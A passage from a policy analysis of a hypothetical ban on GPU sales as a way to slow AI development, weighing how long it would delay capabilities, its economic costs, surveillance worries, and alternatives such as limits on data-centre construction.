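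Gundlach and colleagues discuss assumptions that their result depends on. With an older formula for how loss falls, the gap would take about ten years to peak. The argument also applies best to models that learn to predict a fixed collection of human writing. Developers now also train models by trial and error on mathematics, programming and other tasks, where a model can learn skills absent from its training text. A small difference in loss might also decide who wins a contest such as hacking.

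The evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap-to-run models have closed much of the gap with the best ones. But when they compared models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing.

Epoch AI doubts that a company with a tenth of the leader's compute can make up the difference. Published improvements help both companies equally, so the gap stays tenfold. The follower's best chance is distillation, which could cut the compute it needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Aarne and Petrie add that whoever has the most compute can use its stronger models to defend against weaker ones. They conclude that governments can focus on the most capable models and don't need to keep every ability out of reach forever.

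That reply works well for a licensing system, in which some trusted developers stay ahead, but less well for a total ban, which would hold back the defenders too. Both sides also expect small developers to keep improving. Even if they never catch the leader, they will eventually be able to train any model that can be trained today.

### Published models on one gaming card

Someone who wants a capable model may not have to train one. Using results up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, such as the RTX 5090, could run open-weight models that matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, released in July 2025 with 32 billion weights, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024, and the best models in July 2025 scored 87%.

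At 4 bits per weight, a model of that size takes up 16 gigabytes, half the card's memory. If the gap hasn't changed, someone with a gaming card in December 2026 can run models that score about as well on tests as the best models from late 2025 or the first half of 2026. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests, so the gap in everyday use may be wider.

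Small models also have less room for knowledge and skill. DeepSeek used distillation to pass its R1 model's abilities to smaller models. R1 scored 72% on the same science test, while the versions with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion weights scored 62%, 49% and 34%. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher is unlikely to keep the same broad range of abilities.

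Larger open-weight models need several cards or a server. Epoch AI has estimated that they trail the best models by 5 to 22 months. In July 2026, Alexander expected open-weight models to match Claude Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends held. He writes that nobody knows what will happen then, because developers can't enforce safeguards on a model that anyone can download and change.

A sales ban can't stop people from running published models on computers they already own. Mueller's argument that governments would have to control the whole digital ecosystem is most convincing here, because to remove those models, officials would have to search private computers all over the world. Even Plan A, which would forbid training new open-weight models after 2030, includes no effort to track down the old ones.

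Users can also keep improving the models they have through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Most of the work is generating attempts, and scattered machines can do that well because they don't need to exchange data with each other. Each one downloads the latest weights and sends back its answers. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes how Macs on home connections did this for a small model, whose score on a test rose from 29% to 63%. Prime Intellect used more than 800 groups of machines to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model, in a similar way. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from.

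A ban would still make it harder to serve published models to large numbers of people and to produce new ones, which now cost more than $100 million to train. Developers could keep training models on the chips they have, but those chips would become inadequate if each new model needed a larger training run than the last.

### How long a ban would hold

Companies and volunteers would escape a ban at very different times. Suppose that an ability now takes a training run as large as Grok 4's, and that no published model has it yet. (Grok 4's own abilities are almost certainly available in open-weight models already.) If the computation needed falls threefold a year, the time until someone with less compute can reach the ability is:

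years = log₃ (computation needed today ÷ computation available)

The table also gives the result if progress slows to twofold a year, which means using log₂ instead.

| Computation available | Shortfall | Threefold progress | Twofold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internet run like Covenant-72B | 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 10 years |
| A volunteer network like Folding@home at its peak | 25-fold | 2.9 years | 4.6 years |
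| A leading developer's existing chips | None | No delay | No delay |

A ban would therefore keep such an ability from volunteers for roughly three to ten years. The lower figure assumes a network that nobody has built for AI, and the higher one assumes that training runs over the internet stop growing. Covenant-72B's participants also used AI chips they couldn't have replaced under a ban. But one large algorithmic discovery could shorten all of these times.

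For the leading developers, a ban would slow progress without putting today's abilities out of reach. Their largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year while algorithms improved about threefold, so the effective computation behind their models has grown 15-fold. Without new chips, only the threefold part would continue. In that case a developer would take about two and a half years to make the gains that now take one:

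log 15 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.5

If algorithmic progress also slowed to twofold a year, it would take almost four years. The delay would start late, because a developer could first move chips from other work to training. For example, a company that now uses a tenth of its chips for its largest training run could use all of them. This one-time tenfold gain would equal about two years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year.

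A sales ban would do nothing about models that people have already downloaded. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best models by about a year or less, so a government that waits until a dangerous ability appears in a leading model may have only months before the same ability is free to download. A ban imposed before the model was trained could delay it by years.

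## What a ban would cost and who would oppose it

Nvidia would lose more than any other company if governments banned GPU sales. Its published quarterly revenues add up to about $362 billion for the four quarters to 25 October 2026. In the last of those quarters, data centres brought in 93% of its $115.8 billion revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

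A narrow ban, covering only data-centre AI chips, would end most of Nvidia's business. At the latest quarter's rate, Nvidia would lose about $430 billion of sales a year, and AMD and Broadcom would lose sales too. A wide ban on all powerful GPUs would cost Nvidia at most another $33 billion a year, because its other products bring in only $8.2 billion a quarter. Some of those products, such as computers for cars, might stay legal.

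The wide ban would affect far more people, though. Nvidia's gaming and PC chips brought in $4.3 billion in revenue in the quarter to October 2025, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*. If Nvidia received an average of $500 per chip, it sold more than eight million in those three months.

Waiting would make either ban more expensive. Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion of parts and manufacturing capacity over the next few years, up from $119 billion six months earlier. Much of the latest increase is for memory. If a ban came tomorrow, Nvidia and its suppliers would fight over who pays for parts that nobody could use.

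### The effect on the American economy

The United States spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of its GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026), who was President Obama's chief economist, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that this spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or roughly $100 billion a year. The effect is small because about three-quarters of the extra investment goes on imports. The boom also raised share prices, which made Americans richer and more willing to spend, bringing its total effect on GDP to about 0.6%.

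In Furman's simulation, if the boom and the share-price gains both disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which would be a painful slowdown but not a recession.

Economists disagree about these numbers. According to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026), their estimates of AI's share of American growth in 2025 ranged from zero to 92%, mostly because they treated imported equipment differently. The research firm Capital Economics calculates that a 10% yearly fall in AI spending would take about 0.1% off GDP growth, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026). Multiplying by ten gives a crude estimate of a 1% loss if the spending stopped completely, which is not far from Furman's figure.

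A sudden ban could do more damage than these estimates suggest. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's release, and their shares would fall on the day of the announcement. Furman points out that stock market crashes alone rarely cause recessions. But the economist Jared Bernstein worries that opaque borrowing among AI companies could make a crash worse, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs*. Models like the Fed's are also poor at predicting financial panics. In the same discussion as Bernstein, Paul Krugman suggested that a fall in data-centre spending would mostly affect Taiwan and South Korea, two of the countries whose cooperation a ban would need most.

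Some Americans would gain from a ban. Krugman argues in *AI Versus Everything Else* that AI spending has pushed up interest rates and crowded out other investment. Furman finds that non-residential construction, excluding data centres and power, fell 13% over the past year. A ban would probably lower interest rates, which would help people who want to build factories or buy homes.

### What users would lose

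The table compares what each ban would probably mean for the people who use the chips.

| Use | Narrow ban | Wide ban |
|---|---|---|
| Existing AI services | Keep running, with less room to grow | The same |
| Science | No new GPU supercomputers without an exemption | Laboratories also lose workstation cards |
| Medicine | Slower AI research on drugs | Makers of some scanners also lose the GPUs that process images |
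| Games | Little effect, and perhaps cheaper memory | No new high-end cards |
| Film | Studios can still buy workstation cards | Slower rendering on ordinary processors |

AI companies would have to raise prices or limit use if demand grew faster than the efficiency of their models. The measured economic loss would be small at first. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve economists, finds that AI has had little effect on American productivity so far and that most firms use it lightly or not at all.

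Scientific supercomputers would need exemptions even under the narrow ban. El Capitan, which simulates America's nuclear weapons, contains more than 40,000 AMD chips. According to AMD's specifications, each chip's TPP is over three times the threshold for the top export class. The government would surely exempt El Capitan's successor. Universities would then ask for exemptions too, and each one granted would give smugglers another possible source of chips.

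The greatest harm from a ban may be the delay to new discoveries. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). If a ban made a year's progress take two and a half years, as estimated earlier for the leading developers, his forecast would become about 12 to 25 years. Many people would die in the meantime of diseases that AI might have cured. Amodei sells AI and may be too optimistic, and clinical trials take years however many chips a company has. But anyone who expects AI to be powerful enough to threaten humanity should also expect it to be capable of doing a lot of good, so supporters of a ban can't easily dismiss the harm from delay.

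### Surveillance and controlled medicines

Scott Alexander says fear of a surveillance state is one of the most common objections to Plan A, the American-Chinese scheme for registering and inspecting AI chips. The fear is reasonable where inspectors watch what the chips are doing. A critical essay on *AI 2040* points out that under Plan A, governments could read most of what passes through AI systems by tapping the data centres' optical cables. The plan reserves some computing power for consumer services that keep no record of conversations, but only 100,000 H100-equivalents would carry a firm guarantee, while up to 100 billion would carry none. If people come to run their businesses and election campaigns with AI, a government tapping the cables could learn almost anything about them.

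Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that the chip rules resemble American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, an anxiety drug. A month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14, and most people never notice the rules. He argues that chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them. He guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls about 30% a year.

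He also points out that the Trump administration brought in similar rules in January 2026 for chips sold to China. Sellers had to check their customers' identities and physical security, and hardly anyone called the rules dystopian. He admits that controlled-drug rules cause paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages, and that Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models would be a real loss of freedom.

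The comparison works well for a licensing system, but a complete sales ban is more like the ban on cocaine. Alexander himself blames that ban for no-knock police raids, street searches and drug cartels. A chip ban would probably cause less trouble, because H100s, unlike coca, can't be produced on hidden farms. Still, the smuggling of chips into China suggests that a black market would appear.

The surveillance objection is much weaker against a plain sales ban, which needs no information from inside the chips. It becomes serious if the government also limits how owners use the chips they already have.

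### Home computers and the spread of thresholds

Alexander says nobody would take away a laptop or phone. His readers were more worried about powerful home machines. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten builds computers from old server hardware that becomes cheap when companies replace it, and fears having to register them. Others expect chipmakers to design products just below the limit, developers to buy those instead, and officials to respond by widening the definition until it covers nearly every computer.

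Another commenter answered that laws draw arbitrary lines all the time. American food inspectors object to apple butter if it averages four or more rodent hairs per 100 grams, though four hairs are not meaningfully worse than three. A critic replied that buyers pay extra for faster chips but not for more rodent hair, so manufacturers will always build chips as close to the limit as they can.

Nvidia's record supports the critic. The company designed the H20 and the RTX 4090D to fall just under American thresholds, and officials later restricted the H20 anyway. A narrow ban could reduce the problem by setting its threshold far above the performance of any gaming card, though officials would have to keep raising it. Plan A's fallback limits on consumer hardware raise the same worry.

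### Who would hold the power

Whoever controls the supply of chips would decide who can build advanced AI. Alexander argues that the alternative is worse, because one company could win the present race and share its power with whichever government controls that company. Plan A is meant to prevent this by making companies publish their research and by spreading chips among countries. It predicts that about ten companies in three to six countries will each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035.

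Alexander concedes that a government could keep the controls and drop the sharing. A commenter on the critical essay argues more generally that the people carrying out any plan to spread power can choose a similar plan that leaves the power with them. One of Plan A's designers replied that this is also true of the other plans, and that Plan A would still work with more private computing and without the ban on open-weight models. That is a fair argument for Plan A over doing nothing, since a few companies already own most of the chips, but it does little to address the risk that the government in charge would abuse the system.

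A simple sales ban would need no new authority over data centres, but it would protect the five big American owners of AI compute from new competitors. Supporters who worry about monopoly would need to add rules requiring these companies to rent out chips on fair terms.

The international version of this fear is that one state could cripple another's economy. Under Plan A, either Washington or Beijing could eventually halt the other's chips, which the plan's designers call "mutually assured compute destruction". They expect each side to hold back because the other could retaliate. But the critical essay's writer points out that the damage might be unequal, and that if China's economy depended less on GPUs than America's, China could halt everyone's chips and come out ahead. Leaders would also find it hard to tell a justified shutdown from an attack, because the sign of a dangerous AI project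 might be a group of experts who disagree with each other, rather than something as clear as a nuclear missile launch on radar.

The best answer is to leave out the remote switches. A ban on new sales can't stop a hospital's or a bank's computers overnight, and a country that loses its supply has years to adjust or negotiate. But leaving out the switches gives up the ability to stop a dangerous project quickly, which is the main reason Plan A calls for them.

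### Governments and AI companies in late 2026

Neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed a general ban. President Trump has promised to make the United States the "AI capital of the world", according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). His administration restricts chips for China while encouraging American companies to build. It has also taken smaller safety steps, including a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and support for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies.

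China's five-year plan, adopted in March 2026, calls for AI in every part of the economy, according to *China, America's Chief Competitor in AI, Is Using Data Centers* from the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group that opposes limits on American data centres. Friedman doubts that more evidence of danger would change Beijing's mind, because the Communist Party may prefer weaker AI that it controls to stronger AI under foreign inspection. He also thinks a deal that lets China catch up would struggle to win support in Washington, while Beijing would see one that preserves America's lead as containment. Plan A's designers give it only a 3–15% chance of happening.

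The leading AI companies want to develop AI more slowly but keep buying chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states would get ahead if companies stopped or paused, and that companies can build AI safely. He wants laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a new model to train the next one. Anthropic has delayed training its own next model by at least six weeks.

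None of this would restrict chip sales inside the United States. Amodei wants tighter controls on sales abroad and supports the Chip Security Act and the two other chip bills before Congress, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in one respect by calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

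Critics who fear superintelligence don't think this is enough. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk very small. Thezvi considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, so he and supporters of a ban disagree partly about how dangerous AI is.

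### The votes against data centres

American voters have gone further than their government, though their votes concerned data centres instead of chips. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they favoured limits in 40 of 41 local ballot contests on 3 November 2026. They approved 27 restrictive measures and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centres. Only five of the 27 were full bans. Twelve were partial bans, three were six-month pauses, and the rest included zoning rules and advisory votes.

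Companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to a group that opposes data centres. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. But Wisconsin voters in another poll ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

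These results are weak evidence of support for a GPU ban. Voters talked to campaigners mostly about electricity bills, and also objected to water use, pollution and having no say. Someone who votes against a nearby data centre may use ChatGPT every day and have no objection to the same building in another state.

### Stopping construction instead

A limit on data centres is easier to get than a ban on GPU sales. Towns already control land use, states already issue environmental permits, and both can act without Congress. Officials can also see whether someone is building one. Texas has about a quarter of the planned American buildout (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*), and its governor could pause permits by writing a letter.

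The Texas pause also shows that such a limit may achieve little. Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental agency on 21 September to stop issuing permits to data centres, then lost his election. Mesa (2026) reports in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* that the agency was issuing them again by 16 November. During the pause, an automated system kept approving construction permits for about a month, according to Hawking (2026) in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium*. The projects approved since include a $24 billion SpaceX site with 750 megawatts of gas power, enough to run more than half a million H100s, not counting the power needed for cooling.

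Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised a new moratorium. According to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026), she can probably impose one herself, but she would need lawmakers to end the industry's tax breaks, and Republicans still control the state Senate. She doesn't think she can stop approved projects, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. State laws elsewhere often protect such projects too, as The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains, and owners of existing sites may profit from a moratorium because they would face less competition.

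Many of the local limits are also far too high to matter for AI safety. A common cap is 25 megawatts per site. Not counting cooling, that is enough to power nearly 20,000 H100s, more than a thousand times the 16-chip limit in MIRI's treaty draft. A developer could also build several such sites and use low-communication training to train one model across them.

A construction ban would also let companies keep buying better chips for their existing data centres, which a sales ban would prevent. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200s draws about 14.3 kilowatts, compared with 10.2 for one with eight H100s, but has more than twice the computing power. Replacing the H100s in a full data centre with as many B200s as its power supply allows would therefore raise its computing power by about 60%.

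A national ban on building data centres would slow AI much more than local bans, since most new AI compute goes to the United States and companies can't use chips without power. But it would probably need an act of Congress, as a ban on domestic sales would, and it would push new data centres abroad. The United States would find it harder to inspect those data centres or order their owners to switch them off. A government that mainly wanted to keep compute away from rivals would be worse off.

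The coalition against data centres might not last long enough to get a national ban. According to the Institute for Energy Research, a Senate bill would stop utilities from charging households for the power plants and grid upgrades that new data centres of 20 megawatts or more need. If it passed, it would address the complaint organisers hear most often, and companies could keep filling data centres with new GPUs.
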